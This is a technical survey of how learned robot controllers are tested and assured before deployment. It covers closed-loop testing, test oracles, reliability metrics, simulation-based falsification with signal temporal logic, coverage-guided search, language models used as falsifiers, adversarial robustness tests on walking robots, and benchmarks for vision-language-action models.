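# Testing and assuring learned robot controllers before deployment

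## Learned robot controllers and why they are hard to assure

A learned robot controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Robotics researchers call it a policy. It learns its behaviour from recorded data or by trial and error, instead of following rules an engineer wrote by hand. Assuring a policy means gathering evidence, before the robot goes to work, that it will behave acceptably in its operating conditions, i.e., the places, objects, people, weather, lighting and tasks it is intended for. Engineers have long assured hand-written control software with written requirements, code review, test suites and sometimes mathematical proof. Most of these methods assume that someone can read the program and can state what it should do, and neither assumption holds very well for a learned controller.

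### The closed loop

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) worked with the Donkey Car, an open-source electric model car at one-sixteenth scale that has to follow the middle of a track. Its camera is the sensor. The controller turns each image into a number between −1 and +1, which a servo motor converts into a wheel angle of up to 25 degrees to either side. The car itself, with its mass, tyres and motor, is the plant, the physical thing under control. The environment is everything else that matters, including the track, the light and any objects left in the lane.

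As the car moves, its camera view changes, so each steering command affects the input from which the controller computes the next one. This cycle is the closed loop. A system in which software senses and acts on a physical process in this way is a cyber-physical system. Examples include aircraft, chemical plants, and toy cars. In a column for Communications of the ACM, a safety engineer with nearly forty years in the field argues that unsafe control actions most often occur because the controller's internal model of the process differs from its real state, so the controller issues a command suited to a different situation. In the car, such a mismatch would occur if the network classified a strip of sunlight as a lane border.

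Because of the loop, testing the network alone is quite different from testing the whole car as it drives. Testing the network alone means feeding it recorded images and comparing its steering with what a human driver did. Stocco and colleagues call this model-level testing and liken it to unit testing in ordinary software. They ran three lane-keeping networks in a simulator and on a physical track. The steering predictions in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths and the networks' uncertainty about their own outputs differed significantly. The team concluded that testing on recorded images alone is not viable.

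### From written rules to trained networks

Auriga, a 1:10 scale car that its builders describe in *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026), follows its lane with hand-written steering laws. One of them, pure pursuit, picks a point on the lane some distance ahead and steers along the arc that leads there. In its textbook form the wheel angle is

δ = arctan(2L sin α / d)

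where L is the distance between the axles, d the distance to the chosen point, and α the angle between the car's heading and the direction of that point. Every quantity has a name and a unit, and an engineer who finds the car cutting corners can guess that d is too large. That does not make the controller proven. Auriga's builders set its parameters by repeated trial, as most people do.

A controller can be only partly learned. In *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing*, Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026) kept the pure-pursuit geometry and trained a network to choose two of its parameters, the look-ahead distance and a steering gain, at every step from the car's speed and the curvature of the track. In simulation and on a real car, this gave better lap times, accuracy and smoothness than fixed settings. A reader of the code can still see that the car aims at a point on its line,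 but can no longer easily tell how far ahead that point will be or how sharply the car will turn.

The training method in that case was reinforcement learning. Developers write a reward, a formula that scores each moment of behaviour, and an algorithm runs a very large number of attempts, adjusting the network to raise the total score. The attempts nearly always happen in simulation, since a physical robot could not survive or complete enough of them. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, used this method to train a controller for a 22-kilogram, four-legged robot with wheels for feet. The main reward was for matching a commanded velocity, with further terms for torque, abrupt changes of action and a level body. The simulated robot moved to harder terrain after a successful attempt and back to easier terrain after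 a failed one. The simulator also added sensor noise and random delays so that the controller would cope with real hardware. The physical robot later covered a route of about 2.8 kilometres with pavements, a park and stairs. Conventional software still handled localisation and route planning above the learned controller, which is a common arrangement.

Imitation learning needs no reward. For the Donkey Car, a person drives with a game controller while the software stores every image with the steering and throttle at that instant. Training then fits a network to reproduce the person's commands. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) credits large-scale imitation learning with the most compelling recent results in robot manipulation, including folding clothes, making coffee and assembling objects.

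A vision-language-action model, or VLA, extends the idea to written instructions. This large learned controller takes camera images and a sentence such as "pick the apple" and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a model already trained on text and images from the internet. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) describes how, at each decision, the model receives the images, the instruction and the robot's joint state, and outputs a chunk of future commands, 4 in one current model and 50 in another. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the next decision, and new images don't affect its motion until then.

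### Faults, failures and test oracles

Software engineering has settled terms for things going wrong, and the usual reference for them is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the system departs from correct service, such as a car leaving its lane. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong steering value. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. The fault might be a misplaced minus sign in a hand-written controller, while in a learned one it may be a bend missing from the human driver's demonstrations or a badly weighted term in the reward, and it often has no single location. A service fails when it breaks its specification, but also, as people tend to forget, when the specification did not adequately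 describe what the system was for.

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, divides a test case into four parts, following the international testing standards. Its running example is a robot waiter. The precondition is that the robot starts in the kitchen with a map in memory. The test input is an order to carry a dish to a table, perhaps with chairs in the way. The expected outcome is that the robot arrives without touching anyone or exceeding 0.8 metres per second. The postcondition is the state of the robot and the room afterwards, including the logs. A rollout is one run of the controller from start to finish, in simulation or on hardware.

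A rule, program or person, called the test oracle, must then decide whether the rollout was acceptable. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect the test oracle problem. It hardly arises for a sorting program but is severe for robots, because a task that a person states in three words leaves most of what they want unsaid. Benchmarks for VLAs mostly use an oracle that checks the final state, so a run passes if, for example, the gripper holds the apple at the end. Valle and colleagues object that such an oracle ignores dropped objects, collisions and clumsy motion along the way. *MANGO* (2026) points out that it also gives every kind of failure the same verdict, so the verdict doesn't show what went wrong.

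### Capability, reliability, robustness and safety

Claims that a robot "works" tend to conflate capability, reliability, robustness and safety. Capability is whether the controller can do the task, and a success rate on a benchmark measures it. Reliability is more demanding. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define it as dependable performance of the intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, with clear evidence. In their view, there is no reliability claim to assess unless someone has defined failure, the conditions and the evidence. Robustness is how well behaviour holds up when conditions change. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

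Consistency and robustness are calculated differently from average success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, take its success rate p, and score consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks. Two cars could each complete half their laps, with one always finishing on five tracks and always crashing on five others, and the other having an even chance on every track. The first would score 1 for consistency and the second 0, and only with the first could an operator choose tracks where the car will finish. Robustness is success under disturbance divided by success without it, capped at 1. A car that finishes 40% of its laps in both good and dim light therefore gets a perfect robustness score, even though it fails to finish most of its laps.

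Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, a broader meaning than the one used here. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found only small gains in reliability alongside large gains in accuracy. They tested software agents that call tools, so their definitions are more useful for robots than their numerical results.

People confuse reliability and safety more often than any other pair of properties. The column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably produces its chemicals but pollutes the land around it. Likewise, the small car might follow the centre line perfectly and drive over a hand lying across it. A car that cuts its motor at the slightest irregularity would harm nobody, but it would be unreliable because it would never finish a lap.

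### Why learned behaviour resists ordinary assurance

The first obstacle is that nobody has fully written down the requirement. For the cloned Donkey Car, it is in effect to steer as a particular person steered, including on the corners that person took badly. With reinforcement learning, it is whatever the reward favours. The Go2-W shows how this can go wrong. The policy that Matsuzawa's team trained for rough terrain drove well and climbed steps of up to 24 centimetres, but it concentrated load and heat in particular joints, as the manufacturer's own controller did, and this ruled out long runs. Joint temperature was not among the policy's inputs, and the reward's torque term had evidently not been enough to spread the load. The team suspected that the hips were gradually splaying outward, so they trained a second policy that lifts its feet at intervals, and kept the first for stairs. They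 could do this because a person had noticed the heat, which a test suite that checked only velocity and balance would have missed.

The Communications of the ACM column goes further, arguing that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, so testing, which compares software with its requirements, cannot establish safety. This is one investigator's reading of hundreds of accident reports about software in general, and it does not show that the same proportion holds for learned controllers. If anything, the problem should be worse for them, because part of the requirement is no longer written down for anyone to review. Writing it down afterwards is also hard. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) observes that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, while pixels and neural activations are precise but have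 no readable meaning.

Learned controllers are also hard to assure because no line of code corresponds to a behaviour. One of the networks in the Donkey Car study has three convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and five fully connected layers, but no part of it is a rule for left-hand bends. Code review therefore reveals little about how the controller will behave, and test coverage loses its usual meaning. Researchers proposed measuring the share of artificial neurons that tests activate (neuron coverage) instead of the lines of code they run, but according to Zheng and colleagues, neuron coverage correlates only weakly with the discovery of defects. Retraining a network to correct its driving on one bend also alters weights it uses on others, so the fix can change how it drives there too.

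Using a learned controller also changes the design around it. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared conventional and reinforcement-learning versions of eight control systems, including a cruise control, a wind turbine and a rocket lander. On average, the learned versions had 25.7% more core functional blocks in their design diagrams and 20.5% more connections. These counts exclude the network's weights, which are arguably the larger part of the problem.

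Then there is the loop itself, through which small errors can compound. Suppose that the network adds a fresh deviation of ε at every step, and that the loop multiplies whatever deviation already exists by a factor a. After n steps the car is off its path by

ε(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = ε(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

Suppose ε is one millimetre. If a is 0.9, because the controller corrects a little at each step, the deviation never exceeds 10 millimetres. If a is 1.1, the deviation reaches about 1.16 metres after 50 steps, which take two and a half seconds at twenty images a second. The error on each image is the same in both cases, so a test on recorded images could not distinguish the two controllers. A human driver who stays near the centre supplies few examples of recovering from the edge, and a is likely to rise above 1 there.

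Researchers have known of the effect since the first imitation-learning work in 1988. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the dynamics are stable both with and without feedback. The instability comes from how the plant and an imperfect copy of the expert interact. The problem is milder when actions come from a finite list, but *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarizes the result for continuous control as meaning that no change to the learning procedure alone removes the problem. The result concerns worst cases, and demonstrations that cover the space well do avoid the growth, but a buyer of a robot usually cannot tell whether the demonstrations had that coverage.

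Finally, a good average score reveals little about conditions that nobody tested. Suppose 5% of the car's test laps have low sun in the camera, and the car fails all of those laps and passes the rest. It scores 95%, but in a hall where the sun is low for half the working day, it will fail half the time. If the test set had included no low-sun laps, the score would have been 100% and the data would have contained no sign of the problem. According to Agia, VLAs remain highly sensitive to factors including object shape and position, lighting, scene context and the phrasing of instructions, and designers may be unable to anticipate some of the resulting failures.

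### Five testing gaps

A passed test supports deployment only to the extent that the test resembles the deployment. A testing gap is a difference between the two.

The clearest difficulty is that a robot can meet conditions that were never tested. For example, a tester might give a robot arm the instruction "pick up the apple" a hundred times, but its first owner might use an untested wording, such as "take the apple from the table".

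A controller can also meet a test's pass criterion while causing harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added up to eight safety rules per task to two existing simulated benchmarks for robot arms, without changing the tasks. The rules cover behaviour such as contact force, tilting a held object and pushing bystander objects. Fifteen policies had success rates above 90% on the tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs still broke a rule. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke one. Some of these violations are slight, since moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres counts, and the share depends on which rules are chosen. *SafeManip* (2026), which used different rules and policies, reports unsafe shares of 3% to 27% on the same tabletop benchmark. Both papers found unsafe runs among the successes, so reaching the goal does not show that a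 run was safe.

An inaccurate simulator can make a controller look better or worse than it is. Chur and colleagues note that friction, deforming materials and sensor noise are hard to model. When Stocco's team degraded their car's camera images, the car failed more often and more severely on the physical track than in the simulator. With adversarial images, which contain small changes meant to fool a network, the car did worse in the simulator.

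When a controller is tested in too few trials, a good score can be due to luck. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the winning entry of a simulated household-robot contest, using its published weights and seeds and ten trials per task. On three tasks, the score differed from the official one by more than 27%. They suspect the cause was small random variations in how the simulator renders light and shadow. Ten trials can hardly distinguish that explanation from chance, and readers need confidence bounds to judge how far to trust any such score.

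The last gap arises when the controller has changed since the test. Fan and colleagues retrained one VLA on their own safety labels and raised its share of safe runs on one group of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%. But every measurement made before the retraining describes the old controller. Pan and colleagues conclude that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use, and that any change requires new tests of the parts it affects.

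### What a result rules out

The evidence for a learned controller comes from automated searches for failures in simulation, benchmarks that disturb the conditions in a controlled way, trials on physical robots, formal proofs, repair experiments and records from robots in service. Zheng and colleagues regard testing, proof and checks at run time as complementary, and a safety case, the structured argument for putting a system into use, has to combine them. These kinds of evidence differ in what they can rule out. A single run in which the car leaves the track disproves the claim that it never does. A thousand clean runs make a high failure rate implausible, but only for that track, that pass criterion and those weights, and only for the simulated car if the runs took place in a simulator. A proof can exclude every violation of a stated requirement, but only within a mathematical model of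 the car and its surroundings, and according to the Communications of the ACM column, no complete model exists for complex physical systems.

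## Searching for failures in simulation

Falsification is an automated search for an input or situation that makes a system violate a stated requirement. Engineers developed it for conventional cyber-physical systems, which are often too complex to prove safe but easy enough to simulate. A search can take hundreds or thousands of runs and aims to cause failures, so engineers nearly always run it in simulation. The failures it finds may not occur on hardware.

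### From a requirement to a margin

The search needs a requirement that a computer can check, usually written in signal temporal logic (STL). Basic STL statements compare a signal, which is a quantity that changes over time, with a limit, as in speed ≤ 120. Larger formulas combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", and specify when they must hold. "Always" (□) means at every moment in a given time interval, and "eventually" (◇) means at least once in the interval.

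A program can evaluate such a formula as true or false, and it can also compute the margin, which measures how far the run was from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. For a single comparison, the margin is the distance to the limit, here 120 − speed. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. Every run then gets one number, positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if it violated it.

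*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. With full throttle early in the run and none afterwards, the speed peaked at 119.6 within those 20 seconds, a margin of +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it peaked at 120.2, a margin of −0.21. The car in the first run passed 120 shortly after the 20 seconds ended, which the formula does not count as a violation.

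The input must also be a list of numbers, because an optimiser cannot search over every possible curve. Here, seven values set the throttle at evenly spaced times, three set the brake, and the simulator interpolates between them. The optimiser searches for ten numbers that make the margin negative.

### A cruise controller that must keep its distance

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed unless the car ahead is too close. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, state its main safety requirement as

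□[0,50] (d_rel ≥ d_safe)

where d_rel is the distance to the lead car and d_safe the distance that the controller must keep. The margin of a run is therefore

ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 50 of (d_rel(t) − d_safe(t))

and the search controls the acceleration of the lead car.

The following numbers are invented. Both cars travel at 20 metres per second, 45 metres apart, and the required distance is 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the follower's current speed. After ten seconds, the lead car brakes for five seconds at a strength the optimiser chooses. Distances are in metres, and the rows shown include the smallest difference in each run.

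| Time (s) | Actual / required, braking at 1 m/s² | Difference | Actual / required, braking at 2 m/s² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.0 / 38.0 | 7.0 | 45.0 / 38.0 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 43.5 / 37.3 | 6.2 | 42.0 / 36.6 | 5.4 |
| 14 | 40.0 / 35.2 | 4.8 | 35.0 / 32.4 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 36.5 / 33.1 | 3.4 | 28.0 / 28.2 | −0.2 |
| 18 | 34.5 / 31.7 | 2.8 | 24.0 / 25.4 | −1.4 |
| 20 | 34.0 / 31.0 | 3.0 | 23.0 / 24.0 | −1.0 |

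With no braking, the margin is 7.0. Braking at 1 m/s² lowers it to 2.8. If the trend continues, the margin will reach zero at about 1.7 m/s², so the optimiser tries 2 m/s² next and gets −1.4, which is a violation. A test that reported only pass or fail would have passed both of the first two runs, without showing that harder braking reduces the margin. The cars are still 23 metres apart at the end and have not crashed, so how much the violation matters depends on how appropriate the required distance is.

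Real searches vary many parameters at once, and the margin rarely falls linearly as they change. Most tools therefore use optimisers that need no derivatives, such as simulated annealing and CMA-ES. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse input to escape a local minimum. CMA-ES samples candidates from a probability distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the best ones.

The margin can also be a poor guide. Arjomandbigdeli's team found that for requirements about which gear a car is in, the margin stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 because gears change in whole steps, so small changes to the input have no visible effect on it. When a requirement combines engine speed in the thousands with road speed in the tens, the larger quantity can mask the smaller.

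### The 2022 benchmark of learned controllers

Before 2022, there was little public material on how well falsification worked for learned controllers. Song and colleagues assembled nine simulated systems from seven industrial domains, including cruise control, parking, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, engine fuel control and a wind turbine. Each system came with a conventional controller. The team used reinforcement learning to train replacements and compared the two kinds of controller on 100 random inputs per system.

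The conventional controllers did at least as well as the learned ones on hard safety requirements in seven of the nine systems. The learned controllers were better for a steam condenser and a water tank, where the conventional controllers briefly overshot their limits, and worse for parking and the wind turbine, which have several outputs or requirements to balance. For every system, at least one controller never violated its safety requirement on the random inputs, so random sampling could reveal little more about that controller.

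The team then ran four optimisers from two established tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, 30 times each on every controller, with at most 300 simulations per run. The table shows how many of the 30 runs found a violation of the hard safety requirement. TD3 and PPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms, and SOAR is an optimiser that restarts adaptively.

| Controller | Nelder–Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) |
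|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, learned (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Chemical reactor, conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chemical reactor, learned (all three) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Song and colleagues concluded that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. Tools did miss violations in the learned cruise and fuel controllers. But two of the four optimisers also missed the violation in the conventional fuel controller, so search can be unreliable for conventional controllers too. The chemical reactor results are ambiguous. Across the whole benchmark, no tool found a violation in 12 of the 23 learned controllers, compared with one of the nine conventional ones. Either safer controllers or weaker searches could explain the difference. *RQ2*, a page on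 the benchmark's companion website, gives both explanations. It says that some of the learned controllers perform better, and suggests that others have more local minima, which are inputs from which every small change makes the margin larger although a violation exists elsewhere.

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems through the Lens of Synthesized Proxy Programs* (2024) still counts only a few early attempts at falsifying such systems. Its method uses a proxy, a simpler program that imitates the learned controller. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) model the entire system instead. They record simulated runs, train a neural network or a decision tree to reproduce them, and search that model for a violation. They then check any violation in the original simulator. If it does not occur there, the neural-network version of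 the method excludes it and searches again. This check matters because the model does not reproduce the system perfectly, and an optimiser searching for violations will readily exploit the model's errors.

### Coverage as a guide, and the dispute about neurons

The margin depends only on the system's outputs, so a search that follows it can get stuck in one unpromising region and leave most of the controller's behaviour untested. Coverage measures address this by recording how much the tests have exercised.

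*FalsifAI* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) measures the activity of the controller's neurons during a run. Its eight coverage criteria account for time because a controller makes a long series of decisions. The simplest counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold at any instant, and a variant requires the neuron to be among the k most active. Two more require the same activity to last for a minimum period. The other four detect change, such as an output that rises by a set amount within an interval or climbs steadily through it. The search keeps a queue of input signals, simulates variations of them, and prioritizes those that raise coverage while continuing to reduce the margin.

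The team tested the method on three systems with six requirements and 18 neural controllers. The method clearly outperformed existing tools guided by the margin. It did not always beat a version guided by coverage of the input space instead of the neurons, although the team judged neural guidance better overall. Some of the gain may therefore come from searching more widely, regardless of which coverage measure guides the search.

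A search can also aim to cover the outputs. Ernst and Fejlek (2024) do this with rapidly exploring random trees, a technique from robot motion planning. It picks a random target and extends the tree from the closest state already reached. States bordering unexplored regions are closest to the most targets, so the tree grows into those regions.

Researchers disagree about whether neuron coverage correlates with finding faults. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on coverage-guided methods, which date back to 2017. The usual procedure mutates existing test inputs, keeps those that raise coverage, and stops when coverage reaches a threshold or the computing budget runs out. It is based on the assumption that greater coverage makes errors more likely to appear, but the survey lists the relation between the two as an open problem.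 Zheng and colleagues, cited above, report that the correlation is weak.

Testers can use neuron coverage to choose which inputs to try next, and the *FalsifAI* results support this use. Coverage doesn't need to show whether a run is a violation, because testers still use the margin for that. Coverage is only a sound basis for stopping the tests if high coverage means that few faults remain, which those experiments did not examine. There is reason to doubt this. Running a line of ordinary code can expose a fault on that line, but a neuron can be active in many harmless situations, and a failure may need a particular combination of values across many neurons that the tests have already marked as covered.

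### Language models as falsifiers

A numerical optimiser has no built-in information about cars, so it needs trial runs to find that more throttle means more speed. In September 2026 Arjomandbigdeli's team replaced the optimiser with a language model. The prompt contains the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten recent attempts, each with its margin, sampled output values and the moment that determined the margin. The model returns one new input, a simulator runs it, and the loop repeats until the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

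The comparison used 21 requirements from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify such systems. Under the rules described in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), participants run their tools on their own machines and submit the inputs that caused violations, and an organiser checks that these inputs break the requirement. The language-model search, using OpenAI's small gpt-5-mini, came first or joint first on 14 of the 21. On six of those, its first simulation violated the requirement in all ten runs.

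The names of the inputs accounted for most of the performance. When a still smaller model, gpt-5-nano, saw the inputs of the speed example only as numbered dimensions, it needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one run out of ten. When it was given the names and the formula, it needed 1.4 on average and always succeeded.

The results are much weaker for learned controllers. Four of the 21 requirements concern two neural controllers, one that levitates a magnet and one that runs a steam condenser. The language model violated one requirement immediately in every run, another in only one run out of ten, and the remaining two in none. Uniform random sampling violated the second requirement in all ten runs, after 38.6 simulations on average. The language model had a budget of 100 simulations and its competitors 1,500, but this difference is unlikely to explain the loss, because random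 sampling usually needed far fewer than 100. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suspect that the approach works less well where names give few clues to cause and effect. Each attempt on the transmission benchmark also took about 82 seconds, so the method suits simulators that are slow or expensive enough to justify the wait.

### Learning where a robot arm fails

VLAs rarely come with an STL formula, and their usual test oracle returns only success or failure, so a search has no margin to guide it. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned prediction of failure instead. The VLA has to pick up the object in a simulated scene, which is one of seven, such as a carrot or a sponge, and its position and orientation vary.

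The search starts by choosing scenes as different as possible from those already tried. Once it has recorded both a success and a failure, it trains a classifier, in the more successful versions a random forest, to predict the outcome from the scene, and retrains it after every run. One version sorts the candidate scenes by novelty and runs the first that the classifier expects to fail. Another gives each candidate a score,

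score = α · p + (1 − α) · d

where p is the predicted probability of failure, d the distance from earlier scenes on a scale from 0 to 1, and α the share of the budget already used, up to a maximum of 0.85. Consider a familiar scene with p = 0.9 and d = 0.1, and a novel one with p = 0.3 and d = 0.9. After 40 of 200 scenes α is 0.2, and the novel scene wins by 0.78 to 0.26. After 160 scenes α is 0.8, and the familiar scene wins by 0.74 to 0.42.

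Kanwal's team tested four VLAs on 200 scenes per search and repeated every search ten times. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the VLA failed.

| VLA | Random scenes | Novelty only | Best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

Novelty by itself added almost nothing. Nearly all the gain came from the learned prediction, which means the failures cluster in regions a simple classifier can find. The extra failures covered as much of the table as before or slightly more, so they were not just repeats of one weakness.

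Kanwal and colleagues describe the result for GR00T-N1.6 as a drop in success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the controller was the same in both cases and only the choice of scenes changed. A failure rate under guided search measures how well the search finds failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often the robot will fail in a kitchen. The experiment was also limited to one simple task in one simulator.

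Testers may instead want to map the boundary between conditions where a controller succeeds and conditions where it fails. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) does this for simulated robot arms that pick up and place objects. The method first spreads 20,000 runs evenly over friction, mass, object size and other conditions, half with a Franka arm and half with another model of arm. It then adds 10,000 Franka runs in the ranges where that arm had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time, on the reasoning that more runs where it nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds would add little information.

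From the Franka data Kim derives a formula for the friction coefficient μ at which an object of mass m kilograms has an even chance of success:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier one. A broader risk model reached an AUC of 0.780 with the extra runs and 0.754 without them. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so random guessing scores 0.5. The improvement is small, and some of it may come from the number of extra runs rather than their location, since they doubled the Franka data.

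The controller in these 30,000 runs was also a hand-written script. *ROBOGATE* tested seven VLAs, but only on a fixed list of 68 scenarios, and all seven failed every one. The study therefore demonstrates boundary sampling, but doesn't show how well it maps the failures of a learned controller. Those failure boundaries may be far less regular than one described by a formula in friction and mass.

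### Toppling a walking robot

The methods so far choose a scene or an input signal before each run, but a learned adversary can choose disturbances while the robot moves. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained neural networks to make four-legged robots fall. The adversary receives the same observations as the walking controller and chooses a small disturbance at every time step. Its reward function penalises each moment the robot stays up and favours tilting, shaking and overloaded joints. Another term keeps the disturbances smooth, because without it they flipped between extremes, unlike real sensor errors. Rewarding the adversary for the opposite of the controller's own reward did not work, because the robot followed its commands badly but stayed on its feet.

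The team first tested a simple controller that walked over flat ground in simulation, with pushes limited to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests, including a constant push and random pushes every two seconds, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, under the same force limit, toppled the robot every time. Withstanding random pushes therefore did not show that the controller could withstand a well-timed sequence of pushes that were no stronger.

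They then attacked a much stronger controller, used by the winning team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held on underground courses. The adversary could alter the commanded velocity by up to 0.5 metres per second and add errors of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its own orientation. Together, these disturbances made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. When the orientation errors were limited to 2°, it stayed upright in both. Within the limits, no single kind of disturbance was enough to make the robot fall, but a combination of any two was enough, whether hostile commands, orientation errors or small forces on the feet.

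A 3° error is realistic, since Shi and colleagues measured errors almost that large while the robot crossed a flat indoor floor. The timing is less realistic, because the adversary adapts every error and command to the robot's current posture, which ordinary noise does not do. They call the risk in operation non-negligible but do not estimate its probability. Their result shows that a controller that rarely fails in the field can have a serious weakness close to normal conditions.

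People are poor at finding such weaknesses by hand. The team gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the robot with joysticks while it ran the simpler controller, and three succeeded. Their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for the learned adversary. The team also used the attacks to train a sturdier controller, which is a form of repair.

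### When to stop, and what a failed search is worth

A basic falsification tool stops at the first negative margin or when its budget runs out. The budget was 300 simulations in the 2022 benchmark and is typically up to 1,500 in ARCH-COMP. Stopping at the first violation makes sense for checking whether the requirement ever fails, but it gives no idea of how many other violations exist. *FATE-VLA* and *ROBOGATE* therefore use their whole budget whatever they find. All these limits reflect how much computing a simulation takes and how long people will wait, rather than a calculation of how much testing is enough.

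A violation is a definite result about the simulated system, and anyone with the simulator can replay the input to see the requirement fail. Testers still have to judge whether the input could occur in practice and whether the requirement was sensible. If the controller or the simulator is partly random, the same scene may succeed on the next attempt, so the violation shows only that the scene can fail.

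An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the search. If a violation exists and each search finds it with probability q, then k independent searches all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. q can vary greatly between optimisers. On one learned cruise controller in the 2022 benchmark, CMA-ES found a violation in 9 of 30 runs, so q was about 0.3 and ten runs would have a 3% chance of all missing it. Nelder–Mead found it in 1 of 30 runs, which raises that chance to 71%. For a new controller, q is unknown. Testers can estimate it by running the same search on similar controllers with known violations, and can use several different optimisers, but the new controller's worst failure may be harder to find than any of the known ones.

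On the neural steam-condenser controller in ARCH-COMP, uniform random sampling found no violation in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each, and the language-model search found none in ten runs of up to 100. A third tool, FReaK, fits a simplified model to earlier simulations and solves for the input with the lowest margin. It found a violation in all ten of its runs, after 45 simulations on average.

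## Robustness benchmarks with controlled disturbances

A robustness benchmark tests every controller on the same set of altered tasks, with the scenes fixed in advance. Its designers start with tasks that controllers already perform and change one factor at a time. The resulting failure rates are a better basis for comparing controllers than those from a guided search, which picks scenes where one particular controller is likely to fail.

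Suppose a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate in 95 of 100 runs. The tester then moves the camera and repeats the runs, keeping the objects, the instruction, the arm's starting pose and the pass criterion unchanged. If the arm now succeeds 38 times, its success rate has fallen by 57 percentage points, to 40% of the original rate. Since nothing else changed, the drop must be due to the camera move or to chance.

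### Randomly generated scenes

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuzzer, a software-testing program that generates large numbers of random inputs. The fuzzer draws target objects from a database, rejects combinations on a hand-made list of impossible ones, such as an apple on top of a ball, and places the objects at random, at least 15 centimetres apart. It can then add other objects, change the brightness and move the camera. The team generated 18,604 scenes for four tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on top of another, and putting it inside another. A pick-up counted as a success if the arm lifted the right object at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames.

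The seven models, released between December 2022 and June 2024, performed poorly even without disturbances. The best one picked up the right object in 34.4% of 1,000 scenes, and no model exceeded 2.3% on either of the last two tasks. Average success at picking up objects fell from 12.8% to 3.3% when the objects were absent from the training data. Rewording the instruction reduced average pick-up success by about a third, although OpenVLA, the only one of the seven built on a large language model, did slightly better with the new wording.

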